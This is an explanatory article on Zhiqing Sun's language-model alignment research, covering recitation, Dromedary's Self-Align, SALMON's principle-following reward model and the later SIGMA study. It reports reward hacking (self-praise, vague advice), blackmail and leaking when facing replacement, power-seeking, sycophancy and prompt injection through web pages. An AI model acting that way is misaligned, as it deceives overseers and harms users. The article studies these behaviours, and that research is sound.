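# Zhiqing Sun's research on self-alignment and easy-to-hard generalization

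## Who Zhiqing Sun is, and the early work on recalling facts before answering (to 2022)

Zhiqing Sun is a machine learning researcher who studies how to train language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, with few labels from people. Two problems recur in Sun's papers from 2022 to 2024. Human labels are expensive, and some tasks are too hard for people to label well. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024), Sun and coauthors argue that human ability limits what a system can learn from human demonstrations and judgements, and they ask how such a system could improve beyond that limit.

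A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. Given the prompt "Why didn't my bread rise?", it may well continue with three more baking questions instead of an answer, since a list of questions is plausible web text. Developers usually fix this in two stages.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a person writes a good answer to a question, such as "The yeast was probably dead, so test it in warm water first." Developers train the model further on many such question-answer pairs, which raises the probability that the model assigns to each word of the written answers. A textbook chapter from NiuTrans, a language-technology group, recommends SFT for tasks that are easy to describe and annotate.

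The second stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model now writes two answers to the bread question. Answer A suggests testing the yeast, answer B suggests a hotter oven, and a person picks A. From many such choices developers fit a reward model, a separate model that gives any answer a numerical score r. The usual fitting rule turns the gap between two scores into a predicted choice:

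P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 73 percent. Fitting adjusts the scores so that the predictions match people's choices as closely as possible. The policy model, which writes the answers, then answers new questions, and reinforcement learning shifts it towards answers that score well. At this stage people only have to recognise good answers, not write them, and the reward model can score far more answers than people could read.

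In *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) compare their method, which needs fewer than 300 lines of human-written rules and examples, with standard pipelines that use more than 50,000 human annotations.

Both stages also assume an annotator who knows something about bread. If the request were instead to find the security holes in a million lines of code, most annotators could not write the answer, and of two long reports they might well prefer the one with the better layout. The reward model would then learn to score layout. Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot reliably judge. In the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike (2024), one of the researchers most associated with the problem, prefers to speak of supervising AI on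 hard tasks instead of supervising an agent smarter than its supervisors, and treats the two as roughly equivalent. Leike's framing suits Sun's work because an experimenter can vary the difficulty of a task.

### Career and public statements

Sun, who also uses the name Edward, earned a bachelor's degree in computer science at Peking University and a PhD at Carnegie Mellon University's Language Technologies Institute. OpenAI's biography of Sun (2025) also lists internships at the Allen Institute for AI, the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab and Google Brain. The dates of Sun's later moves come from a wiki, which is a weaker source. According to IQ.wiki's *Milestones*, Sun joined OpenAI in June 2024, defended the thesis in February 2025, and left for Meta in July 2025. That would mean Sun finished the PhD while working at OpenAI. The Carnegie Mellon affiliation on the papers is therefore out of date.

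Sun joined Meta Superintelligence Labs just after Meta created it. Mark Zuckerberg announced the division at the end of June 2025 in an internal memo obtained by Fortune (2025). It included Meta's existing foundation-model, product and research teams and a new lab.

The thesis is titled "Scalable Alignment of Large Language Models Towards Truth-Seeking, Complex Reasoning ...". The topics IQ.wiki's *Zhiqing Sun* lists for it amount to three ways of getting a reliable model from little supervision. People can write principles, which are plain-language rules for what a good answer should be like, and let a model apply them to its own output. They can give the reward model facts to check answers against, as in the method Fact-RLHF. Or they can label only easy problems and rely on what the model learns from them to carry over to harder ones.

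At OpenAI, Sun worked on agents, systems that take many steps on their own to finish a task. The first was deep research, dated 2 February 2025 in OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025). It browses the web for up to half an hour and writes a report with citations. In a talk for OpenAI that March, Sun said the team trained it by giving a reasoning model a browser that could search, click and scroll, plus a tool for running code, and having it practise on tasks that needed both. One task asked for the title of a paper at EMNLP, a language-processing conference, given only the years to search and the institutions of some of its authors. Finding the paper takes a lot of searching, but anyone who knows the title can check the model's answer in a second. Sun contrasted this training with the older approach of writing instructions into a prompt and hoping the model follows them.

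Sun's clearest public remark on supervision came a few months later, in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Just Released ChatGPT Agent, Its Most Powerful Agent Yet*, an interview with three members of the team behind deep research's successor. Sun said that training could reliably make the model better at a task "as long as you can grade this task". The remark deserves weight because Sun had just trained two such agents. But it does not help with the hard case for scalable oversight, in which nobody can grade the task, and Sun did not discuss that case in the interview. That case was not remote, since Sun also said that the agent beat the human baseline on a data-science benchmark and was in some sense "superhuman in some research tasks".

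In both appearances, Sun's colleagues spoke about safety. Isa Fulford covered privacy and the danger of malicious web pages that feed instructions to the agent. Casey Chu described a monitor that stops the agent when its behaviour looks suspicious, and weeks of testing against misuse for bioweapons. Sun didn't discuss broader AI risks or how governments or companies should govern AI in either appearance, so the papers are a better guide to Sun's thinking.

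### Recitation-Augmented Language Models

The earliest of these papers came from an internship at Google, where Sun studied why a model often fails to answer a factual question even when the answer appeared in its training text. In *Recitation-Augmented Language Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2022) trace the failure to the form of the question. They give the example of a student asked for the tenth decimal of π. The student has probably never read the sentence "the tenth decimal of π is 5", but can recite "3.14159 26535" and count along to the answer. A base model is likewise trained on running text, so they propose having it first write out a relevant passage in the style of that text, and then answer with that passage in its context.

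This method is closed-book, meaning the model has no search engine or documents and relies only on the knowledge stored in its weights during training. The basic version needs no further training because it uses in-context learning, which means steering a model with worked examples in its prompt. If the prompt contains five questions, each followed by a passage, and then a sixth question, the model will usually write a passage for the sixth.

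The full procedure runs as follows.

1. The prompt holds a few questions paired with passages that contain the evidence. The model writes a passage for the new question, with some randomness in its choice of words.
2. A second prompt puts the recited passage ahead of a few questions with their answers. The model gives its most likely answer to the new question.
3. The model repeats this with 20 different passages, and the most common answer wins.

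The vote makes sense because the same fact often appears in several places. For example, an article about London Bridge and another about March 1973 could both say that Queen Elizabeth II opened the bridge on 17 March 1973, and a model that reaches the same date from both is more likely to be right. For questions that need two facts from different articles, the model writes several passages in a row so that later ones can build on earlier ones. In the paper's example, an early passage mentions the Oberoi Group, a hotel company, and the next passage can use that name.

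Sun and colleagues tried this method on four models: PaLM and UL2 from Google, OPT from Meta, and Codex from OpenAI. The questions came from Natural Questions (real Google searches with answers in Wikipedia), TriviaQA (questions by trivia enthusiasts) and HotpotQA (questions that require more than one document). The scores below are the percentage of answers that exactly matched the reference answer. The prompts included four worked examples for HotpotQA and five for the other two datasets. On HotpotQA, they compared the method with chain of thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers.

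| Question set | Model | Direct answer | Chain of thought, 20 samples | Recitation, 20 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | PaLM (62 billion parameters) | 25.8 | – | 28.7 |
| Natural Questions | UL2 (20 billion) | 10.2 | – | 14.2 |
| Natural Questions | OPT (30 billion) | 15.0 | – | 17.8 |
| Natural Questions | Codex | 31.5 | – | 35.8 |
| TriviaQA | UL2 | 48.7 | – | 53.4 |
| TriviaQA | OPT | 45.9 | – | 49.0 |
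| HotpotQA | PaLM | 20.5 | 23.7 | 26.5 |
| HotpotQA | UL2 | 17.0 | 17.7 | 19.0 |
| HotpotQA | OPT | 16.7 | 16.9 | 17.8 |

Recitation scores about one to six points higher than a direct answer in every row. In one comparison, it also reduced the number of labeled examples needed. With five examples and recitation, PaLM scored 28.7 percent on Natural Questions, almost the same as the 29.0 percent it reached with 64 examples and no recitation.

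But the table compares a vote over 20 samples with a single direct answer, and voting helps by itself. The HotpotQA comparison is fairer because chain of thought also got 20 samples. There the lead shrinks to 2.7 points with PaLM, 1.4 with UL2 and 0.9 with OPT. The test had 1,024 questions, so the lead with OPT is nine questions.

The paper's error analysis on TriviaQA breaks the results down by single passage. Adding up the cases that UL2 answered correctly gives about 46 percent accuracy with one sampled recitation, below the 48.7 percent it scored with no recitation. OPT's accuracy also fell, from 46 percent to 43. For these two models on TriviaQA, one random recitation slightly lowered accuracy, and the gain appeared only when the vote pooled many recitations. The main results don't show how much a vote over 20 direct answers would have gained.

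The reason a single recitation can hurt is that the recited passage may be false, or simply beside the point. A passage sampled from UL2 contained the correct answer only 41 percent of the time. When it did, UL2 went on to answer correctly in 81 percent of cases, and when it did not, in 21 percent. Sun and colleagues acknowledge the problem: if the first step produces wrong facts, the second has no means of noticing and tends to repeat them. Nor does the vote rescue everything. For 21 percent of the questions none of UL2's 20 passages contained the answer, and for another 20 percent UL2 did produce the right answer at least once but a wrong one got more votes. (These figures only record whether the answer's words appeared in the passage. A passage could contain them and still be wrong about everything else.)

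More randomness gives the vote a wider range of passages to draw on, but also more invented facts. Sun and colleagues therefore limited the randomness to choosing which paragraphs to recall. Nearly every paragraph in Wikipedia has a unique address made up of its page title, section titles and position, for instance "Child support — Compliance and enforcement issues — Enforcement — Paragraph #2". The model samples several addresses at random, drops the duplicates, and then writes out each paragraph using the most likely words. Since the training text of most models leaves out the section titles, PaLM first had to learn these addresses. The researchers had a model write questions for randomly chosen Wikipedia passages, following a few examples, and then trained PaLM to produce each passage's address and text from its question.

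This raised PaLM's score on Natural Questions from 28.7 to 32.2 percent with five examples, and from 31.3 to 33.2 percent with 64. Some of that gain may come from training on Wikipedia passages a second time, and the comparison cannot separate this from the benefit of more varied recitation. The method matters more for Sun's later work than the scores do. A model turns a handful of human examples into a large training set, which is then used for further training. Sun's next project built a whole assistant this way.

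To compare models' memory with a search engine, Sun and colleagues replaced the recited passages on Natural Questions with the top result from BM25, a standard keyword-search method. UL2 did better with search (16.3 percent against 14.2 with recitation), while Codex, the strongest of the four models, did better with its own recitations (35.8 against 33.2). That is a good result for Codex, but recitation used 20 passages and BM25 supplied only one. Given the passage that human annotators had marked as containing the answer, UL2 scored 41.0 percent and Codex 49.3. Reading more carefully would not have fixed most of UL2's errors with recitation, because it was working from the wrong text.

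Another advantage of a search engine, which these scores do not capture, is that its documents come from outside the model, so a person can inspect, correct or update them. With recitation, the evidence and the answer both come from the model, and Sun and colleagues warn that this may reinforce biases already in the weights. Adding new facts also requires more training. Voting across samples helps with errors that vary between them, but if the model has learned something false and recites it consistently, all 20 samples will contain the same error. Sun still kept the technique, and reciting relevant knowledge before answering became one of the written principles behind Dromedary, the 2023 assistant.

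## Dromedary: an assistant trained from sixteen written principles (2023)

Dromedary is an assistant that Sun and seven coauthors built from LLaMA-65b, a 65-billion-parameter base model from Meta. They presented it as a spotlight poster at NeurIPS 2023, a machine-learning conference. Several open assistants of that year were trained on the output of existing models. Alpaca's developers trained a LLaMA model on answers from OpenAI's Text-Davinci-003, and Vicuna's developers used about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared. Both assistants therefore depended indirectly on the human labels behind OpenAI's models. Sun's team wanted to know how good an assistant could get without training on another assistant's answers. Their method, Self-Align, is a form of self-alignment, which means training a model on answers or judgements that it produced itself under a few human-written rules.

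### The four stages of Self-Align

Self-Align begins by having LLaMA write its own practice questions. Sun and colleagues started from 175 tasks that another research group had written by hand. LLaMA wrote new tasks in the same style, a filter removed the poor and repetitive ones, and the cycle repeated until there were 267,597 prompts. The team then added 20 types of question that a model with no live data is likely to get wrong, such as questions that need real-time information or legal expertise. LLaMA generated topics for each type and wrote questions that fit both the type and the topic, adding another 99,121 prompts. The paper's samples include the request "Give directions from the hotel Regency to the mall."

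In the second stage, LLaMA answers requests, each preceded by a long prompt containing 16 principles and five worked conversations. Principle 1 is to steer users away from illegal or harmful topics, principle 7 is to admit not knowing something, and principle 8 is to recite relevant passages from memory, an idea from Sun's earlier paper. In the worked conversations, the assistant writes "internal thoughts" before it answers, describing the request and naming the principles that apply. For the hotel request, LLaMA wrote that directions need real-time information, so principle 9 applied, which describes the assistant as a static model without live data. It then answered that it had no GPS or traffic data and suggested a navigation app or a local resident. A quality filter kept about 71 percent of the requests, leaving 258,878 pairs of request and answer.

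The third stage, "principle engraving", fine-tunes LLaMA on those pairs after deleting the principles, the worked conversations and the thoughts. In the hotel example, only the request and the reply about missing traffic data remain, and the model learns to reply that way without the deleted text. This frees about 1,700 tokens (the word pieces that a model reads and writes) in every later conversation. Sun and colleagues say that the fine-tuned model also beat the prompted one on alignment benchmarks, but their results tables have no entry for the prompted model.

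The engraved model answered too briefly and sometimes recited Wikipedia without addressing the question. The fourth stage, "verbose cloning", was meant to fix both problems. The team gave the engraved model a prompt describing "Dromedary (extensive)", a version that specialises in long and detailed replies, and collected 358,777 answers. They then went back to the original LLaMA-65b and trained it on these answers without the description. The final model therefore learns to answer the hotel request from a reply that the engraved model wrote when told to be thorough.

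The short answers may partly have been a side effect of the second stage. The principles and examples took up about 1,800 of the roughly 2,000 tokens that LLaMA could handle, so the team capped thoughts and answer together at 256 tokens, or fewer than 200 words. A model trained on such answers would learn to be brief. Its successor, Dromedary-2, used improved examples and a base model that could handle twice as many tokens, and it did well without verbose cloning.

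### Choosing rules first or criticising afterwards

Sun's team took some of its principles from Constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic had published a few months earlier. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) first had a model answer a prompt. When asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, for example, the model recommended an app. The researchers then told the model to point out what was harmful in its answer, using an instruction drawn at random from 16 principles, and to rewrite the answer. The rewrite advised against hacking. They repeated the critique and rewrite up to four times per prompt and fine-tuned a model on the rewrites.

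They then added reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), which works like RLHF except that an AI system picks the better of two answers. Self-Align has no reinforcement learning stage.

The two methods also start from different models. Bai and colleagues used a model already trained with RLHF to be helpful, because a base model is poor at following an instruction such as "criticise your last answer". They still trained their reward model on 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, and used AI feedback instead of human feedback only for harmlessness. Self-Align can start from a base model, LLaMA, because the model only has to continue a pattern of worked examples.

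Self-Align can use only as many principles as fit in its prompt, because the model must see them all at once to choose among them. Constitutional AI uses one principle at a time, so it can have as many as its developers like. Sun and colleagues acknowledge Self-Align's limit and note that Anthropic's Claude already used at least 58 rules.

Criticising an answer lets the model respond to a fault that is actually there. But Bai and colleagues found that the critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, and that large models did about as well when told to rewrite the answer directly.

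### How good was Dromedary?

Dromedary's most striking result was on the multiple-choice version of *TruthfulQA*, where it scored 69 percent. Sun and colleagues reported this as a new record, well ahead of GPT-4. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote the benchmark's 817 questions, which some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception.

This comparison isn't fair, because the two models were tested differently. *No One Size Fits All* (2026) describes the standard scoring, in which the evaluator measures the probability the model assigns to each option as a continuation of the question and counts the most probable one as its choice. A popular myth can win simply because its wording is common on the web. Sun's team instead showed Dromedary one option at a time, asked whether it was true or false, and ranked the options by the result. They took the other models' scores from OpenAI's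 *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). For its main academic benchmarks, OpenAI showed GPT-4 all the options and asked for a letter, though the report does not say whether it did this for TruthfulQA. Either way, GPT-4 never got the true/false prompt. Running GPT-4 or plain LLaMA-65b with that prompt would show how much of the lead came from the scoring.

In another test, models write their own answers. *Orca* (2023), a paper on another LLaMA-based assistant, calls this kind of test preferable and more comprehensive. Dromedary fell well behind Vicuna on it, though Vicuna had only 13 billion parameters. The table gives these results along with those for HHH Eval, in which a model picks the better answer in each of about 200 pairs that test whether the model is helpful, honest and harmless.

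| Test | LLaMA-65b | Dromedary before verbose cloning | Final Dromedary | Stronger rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, truthful | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.84 (Vicuna) |
| TruthfulQA, truthful and informative | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.84 (Vicuna) |
| HHH Eval, overall | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.87 (ChatGPT) |
| – harmless | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.95 (ChatGPT) |
| – helpful | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 (ChatGPT) |
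| – honest | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.80 (ChatGPT) |
| – other | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.91 (ChatGPT) |

Before verbose cloning, Dromedary's share of truthful answers was 17 points higher than LLaMA's, but its share of answers that were both truthful and informative was only 4 points higher. Most of the gain therefore came from truthful answers that weren't very informative. Nobody can rerun this test exactly, because the graders were fine-tuned GPT-3 models and, as *LoFiT* (2024) notes, OpenAI has withdrawn the model they were built on.

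The pattern is similar on HHH Eval, where Dromedary improved by 20 points on harmlessness and hardly at all on the other categories. Each category has about 50 pairs, so the gain in honesty amounts to a single pair. Self-Align seems to have taught LLaMA much more about when to decline than about how to answer correctly.

To test open-ended conversation, Sun's team had GPT-4 write questions and rate the answers for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and detail. GPT-4 preferred Dromedary to Text-Davinci-003 and Alpaca, but preferred ChatGPT and Vicuna to Dromedary. Dromedary did relatively well on questions that need reasoning. When asked for f(2) given f(x) = 5x³ − 2x + 3, it correctly answered 39, while LLaMA, Alpaca, Text-Davinci-003 and Vicuna all got it wrong. Its code was less impressive. When asked for a program that counts how often "a specific word" occurs in a file, Dromedary wrote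 one that counts the word "specific".

Verbose cloning improved the written answers but slightly lowered the multiple-choice scores, a loss that Sun and colleagues call the "verbose tax". They leave its cause open. On HHH Eval the loss is two points, or about four pairs, nearly all in the "other" category, so that test alone is weak evidence that the tax is real. The final model also learned from the output of a model that had itself been trained on its own output, and errors could build up over the two rounds.

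### Broken principles and missing tests

Sun's team admits that Dromedary sometimes made things up in violation of its principles, and warns against treating the method as a definitive guardrail. The training prompt's five worked conversations had covered both of the failures shown in the paper. When a user asked about today's weather in New York, the final model replied with the city's population and area, although one of the conversations showed the assistant answering a weather question by saying it had no live data. Asked "Who is Zhiqing Sun?", Dromedary described a professor in Santa Cruz born in 1966. Another of the conversations contained the same question, with a reply that asked the user for more context. Vicuna handled both questions correctly.

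Both bad answers open with "Here is what I know about", a phrase from the example conversation that demonstrates reciting from memory. My best explanation is that two rules conflicted, and the model followed the one about reciting when it should have followed the one about admitting ignorance.

 The final model writes no internal thoughts, so a reader can't check which rule, if any, it was following.

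Sun and colleagues did not have people rate Dromedary's answers or remove principles to see which ones mattered, though they list both tests as future work. The five worked conversations may have influenced the model more than the principles did. Bai and colleagues varied the number of principles in Constitutional AI and found no significant effect on harmlessness, but their model saw only one principle at a time, so the result may not apply to Dromedary.

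### Fewer than 300 lines

The paper compares Dromedary's "fewer than 300 lines" of human annotation with 77,000 annotations for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that popularised fine-tuning followed by RLHF. The InstructGPT figure is too high as a count of human labels. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, list about 13,000 prompts with human-written answers, 33,000 with human rankings, and 31,000 with no human labels. About 46,000 prompts therefore had human labels, although each ranking required more than one judgement because it covered several answers.

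Dromedary's figure is too low. It counts the 195 seed prompts, the 16 principles and the five conversations, but not the 910 question-and-answer pairs, borrowed from the Vicuna project, that taught the model its own name. It also omits the prompt for long answers and two sample conversations that the team used in the GPT-4 test. With the 910 pairs included, the saving is still large, but the ratio is roughly 40 to 1 instead of more than 250 to 1.

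### SIGMA and training from a written specification

AI companies now write much longer documents about how their models should behave, often called model specs or constitutions. In *SIGMA*, Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues (2026) cite Self-Align as a forerunner and ask whether a model can use such a document to build its own safety training. They start from Qwen 3.6-27B, an open model that can already reason at length.

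Qwen first generates situations that pose a dilemma, across 12 subject areas. The trouble comes from a malicious user, a malicious environment (such as a web page with planted instructions) or a misaligned model. Qwen turns each situation into pairs of tasks that differ in one decisive fact, such as whether the assistant has authorisation, and writes a rubric for grading the answers to each task. It then checks that the rubric is consistent and fits the spec, and that the task is hard enough for Qwen itself to fail at least one rubric item. This produced 14,274 prompts.

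Zhang and colleagues trained on these prompts in two alternative ways. For supervised fine-tuning, Qwen wrote 16 answers to each prompt with the spec in view. The researchers kept the answer with the best rubric score among those that fully satisfied the spec, and trained Qwen on its reasoning and answer. For reinforcement learning, Qwen graded its own answers with this reward:

R = (share of rubric items met) × (share of spec sections met)

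An answer that meets three of four rubric items and all eight sections of the spec earns 0.75. Because the total is the rubric score times the spec score, an answer can't make up for ignoring the spec by doing well on the rubric.

The training used only single chat messages, but the first three rows below come from tests in which the model acts as an agent over many steps.

| Test | Before | Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
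|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm: score on harmful tasks (lower is better) | 22.6 | 14.8 | 14.9 |
| AgentHarm: score on harmless tasks (higher is better) | 76.6 | 76.7 | 76.9 |
| Agentic Misalignment: percentage of unethical actions when facing replacement | 79.1 | 3.8 | 9.0 |
| InstrumentalEval: percentage of power-seeking responses | 56.6 | 19.7 | 28.9 |
| SycophancyEval: percentage correct after the user objects | 84.2 | 86.3 | 85.9 |

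The largest drop is on Agentic Misalignment, which covers only blackmail, leaking and murder scenarios. A version of Constitutional AI's critique stage, trained on prompts that Qwen wrote without SIGMA's checks, did worse overall. Fine-tuning made Qwen slightly worse at hard science questions, lowering its GPQA-Diamond score from 85.2 to 82.0.

SIGMA includes some of the tests that Dromedary lacked. When Zhang and colleagues cut the spec down to its headings, misbehaviour fell less than with the full version, so the explanations seem to help. A spec about safety alone reduced misbehaviour most, but the score on harmless tasks dropped to 66.8. Dromedary's principles are about a sentence each, so they are closer to the headings than to the full spec.

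The experiments are also relevant to Self-Align's decision to delete the internal thoughts. SIGMA's fine-tuning keeps the reasoning. When the researchers turned reasoning off at test time, the rate of unethical actions rose from 3.8 to 38.4 percent, still far below the original Qwen's 84.0 percent without reasoning. Part of the improvement therefore remained without written thoughts, but a model never trained with them might behave differently.

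SIGMA is not alignment from scratch in the sense Sun's team meant, because Qwen had already been trained extensively as an assistant. SIGMA inherits whatever supervision went into that training, much as Vicuna inherited ChatGPT's. Qwen also writes the tasks, checks them and grades the answers, so if it misreads a passage of the spec, the misreading can pass every check and become part of the training. Zhang and colleagues warn that flawed values in a spec could be reinforced this way.

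## SALMON and LLaVA-RLHF: telling the reward model what to look for (2023–2024)

Dromedary learned only by imitation, without a step that compared two answers and rewarded the better one. In *SALMON*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) added that step and asked whether RLAIF could fully replace RLHF when training starts from a base model. Constitutional AI had not answered this question because it started from an RLHF-trained model. *SALMON* appeared at ICLR 2024, a machine-learning conference.

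The main obstacle was reward hacking, in which the policy model raises its score without giving better answers. An ordinary reward model applies one fixed standard, and a policy model trained against it for long enough tends to learn to exploit its flaws. Developers usually respond by having people compare the latest model's answers and retraining the reward model on those comparisons. Meta collected such comparisons weekly, over five rounds, for LLaMA-2-Chat. SALMON's reward model takes written principles as part of its input, so developers can change what it rewards by editing those principles.

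### How SALMON works

Sun's team fine-tuned LLaMA-2-70b, a newer base model from Meta, with an improved version of Self-Align. The resulting model then wrote two answers, A and B, to each of about 9,800 prompts from OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations.

The same model also judged the answers. It received both answers and one principle, for example that a response should be concise, and had to pick the better one. The team took the difference between the log probabilities of "A" and "B" as the preference score. Language models often favour an option because of its position, so the team asked again with the order swapped and averaged the two results. They did this for ten principles.

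To build a training example for the reward model, the team drew a few of the ten principles at random and turned some of them into their opposites. The principle with the largest score gap then decided, alone, which answer counted as better. The paper works through a case with three principles:

| Principle | Score of A | Score of B | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 2 | 1 | A, by 1 |
| Ethical (negated) | 3 | 5 | A, by 2 |
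| Specific | 6 | 5 | A, by 1 |

B is more ethical than A by two points, which is the largest gap, but the negated rule favors the less ethical answer, so the label goes to A. With the ordinary rule, it would have gone to B. The answers are the same in both cases, so the reward model can predict the label only by using the text of the principles. Sun and colleagues also found that the negated rules helped the reward model interpret prohibitions.

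The reward model is a copy of LLaMA that outputs a single number. Training minimises the Bradley–Terry loss, which rests on the formula for predicted choices in RLHF:

L(r_θ) = −E[ log σ( r_θ(x, y_i) − r_θ(x, y_(1−i)) ) ]

Here x is the prompt, y₀ and y₁ are the two answers, y_i is the preferred one, and y_(1−i) is the other. The score is r_θ, where θ stands for the weights that training adjusts. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) turns a score gap into a probability, and E is the average over all labelled pairs. If the preferred answer scores 2 and the other scores 1, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the loss is 1.31. In SALMON, the input text includes the principles as well as x and y.

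The last step trains the policy model with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that keeps each update small. It minimises this loss:

L(π_RL) = −E[ r_θ(x, y) − β · KL( π_RL(y|x) ‖ π_INIT(y|x) ) ]

π_RL(y|x) is the probability that the policy model in training gives answer y to prompt x, and π_INIT is the same probability before reinforcement learning began. E now averages over the training prompts and the answers that the policy model writes. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model has moved from its starting point: it is the average of log(π_RL / π_INIT) over the model's answers. The number β sets the price of moving, and SALMON uses 0.02. An answer that has become 150 times more likely than at the start therefore costs 0.02 × log 150, or 0.1 points of reward. This penalty discourages the model from drifting into strange text that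 happens to score well.

For each prompt, the reward model receives three principles drawn at random from a new list of 14. The team made the principle on consistent reasoning more likely to be drawn for reasoning problems, and the principle on ethics more likely to be drawn for prompts meant to provoke harmful answers.

Sun and colleagues added two bonuses to the principle-based reward, one for replying in the user's language and one for length, because they found that their self-trained judge sometimes struggled to tell which answer was more helpful. On general questions the length bonus is 5 × (tokens in the answer / 1,024), so about 200 extra tokens add one point. A one-point gap corresponds to a 73 percent preference in the Bradley–Terry formula. On reasoning problems the multiplier is −2, so longer answers lose points.

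### Three reward hacks and their repair

In early runs, the policy model developed three habits that scored well without helping the user. It gave general advice instead of a concrete solution, praised its own answers at the end, and taught too much, for instance by adding a similar worked example after solving a maths problem.

For each habit, the team wrote another principle and added it to the reward model's input during reinforcement learning. One principle, against self-praise, reads "The AI should avoid commenting its own response". The team needed no new preference labels and kept the same reward model.

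They tested this fix on pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human preferences, after inserting a passage that begins "This response perfectly engages with the instruction". The table shows how often each model picked the answer that people had preferred, as a percentage of pairs, where guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Helpfulness pairs | Harmlessness pairs | Helpfulness pairs with self-praise |
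|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained only on existing preference data | 71.8 | 70.3 | 56.3 |
| SALMON with helpfulness principles | 72.1 | 64.1 | 17.3 |
| SALMON with safety principles | 59.2 | 71.2 | 15.0 |
| SALMON with a rule against self-comment | 69.8 | 66.9 | 89.8 |
| Fine-tuned model as judge, asked which answer is more helpful | 68.4 | 44.2 | 20.0 |

Adding the one-sentence rule raises accuracy from about 17 to 90 percent. But that is well above the 69.8 percent that the same setup scores on the original pairs, even though self-praise doesn't make answers easier to judge on their merits. The self-praise evidently went into the worse answer of each pair, so the reward model could get most pairs right by marking down whichever answer contained it. The test therefore measures how well the model follows the new rule more than how well it judges answers.

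The weakness probably came from having the model judge its own responses. The reward model trained only on existing preference data still scored slightly above chance when responses contained self-praise. The fine-tuned model, which supplied SALMON's labels, scored 20 percent, and the reward model trained on those labels did no better until the team added the rule.

This kind of repair starts with a person reading the answers and recognising a pattern. Sun and colleagues found all three habits by inspection, and suggest that language models might later summarise such patterns automatically. Self-praise is obvious to any reader, but a policy model that earned reward with convincing, incorrect proofs would be much harder to catch. Its score would rise, and nobody would know which principle to write.

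Having the right principle may not be enough either. SALMON's principles included one against sharing false information, but the finished assistant still made up facts. A reward model can enforce that principle only if it can identify false claims.

### How good was Dromedary-2?

The finished assistant, Dromedary-2, scored 7.37 on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations that GPT-4 grades out of ten. LLaMA-2-Chat scored 6.88, ChatGPT 7.94 and GPT-4 9.00.

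| Test | LLaMA-2-Chat (70b) | Dromedary-2 before reinforcement learning | Dromedary-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, score out of 10 | 6.88 | 6.91 | 7.37 |
| AlpacaEval, percentage of wins over Text-Davinci-003 | 92.66 | – | 88.32 |
| TruthfulQA, truthful | – | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| TruthfulQA, truthful and informative | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| HumanEval, percentage of coding problems solved | 35.0 | – | 40.6 |

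Before reinforcement learning, the two assistants were level on MT-Bench, so nearly all of Dromedary-2's lead came from SALMON. Some of the improvement looks real. In one example, which Sun and colleagues say they cherry-picked, the task was to find the remainder when twice a number is divided by 4, given that the number leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 10. The earlier model answered 8, which is impossible because the remainder when dividing by 4 must be less than 4. The final model correctly answered 0.

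Length may explain another part of the gain. Sun's team added a reward bonus for longer answers, partly because RLHF-trained AI assistants, like the judge here, tend to prefer them. The team did not compare answers of equal length and left human evaluation to future work. LLaMA-2-Chat did better on AlpacaEval, which also used GPT-4 as the judge.

The principles clearly change what the reward model prefers. Switching from helpfulness rules to safety rules lowered its accuracy on helpfulness pairs by 13 points and raised it on harmlessness pairs by 7. Their effect on the policy model is less certain. When the team trained LLaMA-2-70b separately with helpful, harmless and honest principles, each version gained two or three points in its own category of HHH Eval, a difference of only one or two questions. Sun and colleagues also say that suitable principles reduced false refusals in LLaMA-2-Chat,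 but the evidence they report is a rise in its MT-Bench score from 6.88 to 6.95, and they give no count of refusals.

### What "0 preference annotations" leaves out

SALMON lists Dromedary-2 as using 6 human demonstrations and no human preference annotations, compared with 27,540 demonstrations and 1,418,091 preference annotations for LLaMA-2-Chat. However, the team trained the reward model on 160,000 human preferences from HH-RLHF and 160,000 preferences from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) before training it on SALMON's own labels.

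People also produced the preferences in the second set, although Sun and colleagues call it "synthetic". Stanford describes them as collective human preferences, which the dataset's creators inferred from votes on Reddit. When a later comment has a higher score than an earlier one under the same post, the creators treat the later comment as preferred, because the earlier one had more time to collect votes. Nobody labelled these pairs to train a model, which may be what Sun and colleagues meant by "synthetic".

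Zero is defensible as a count of new annotations for Dromedary-2, and LLaMA-2-Chat's figure also leaves out the public preference data that Meta used. But about 320,000 human preferences still went into Dromedary-2.

Those preferences seem to have mattered. The reward model scored 71.8 percent on helpfulness and 70.3 percent on harmlessness before training on SALMON's labels, and at best 72.1 and 71.2 percent afterwards. SALMON's own labels made the reward model steerable but hardly improved its agreement with people. The test pairs come from the same dataset as half of the earlier training data, which favours the earlier version. The paper does not include a SALMON reward model without that earlier training, which would show whether the preferences mattered.

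The count of 31 principles is also too low. It includes the 17 for Self-Align and the 14 for reinforcement learning, but omits the ten used to produce the labels (five of which appear word for word among the 14), the negated versions of those ten, and the three rules against reward hacks.

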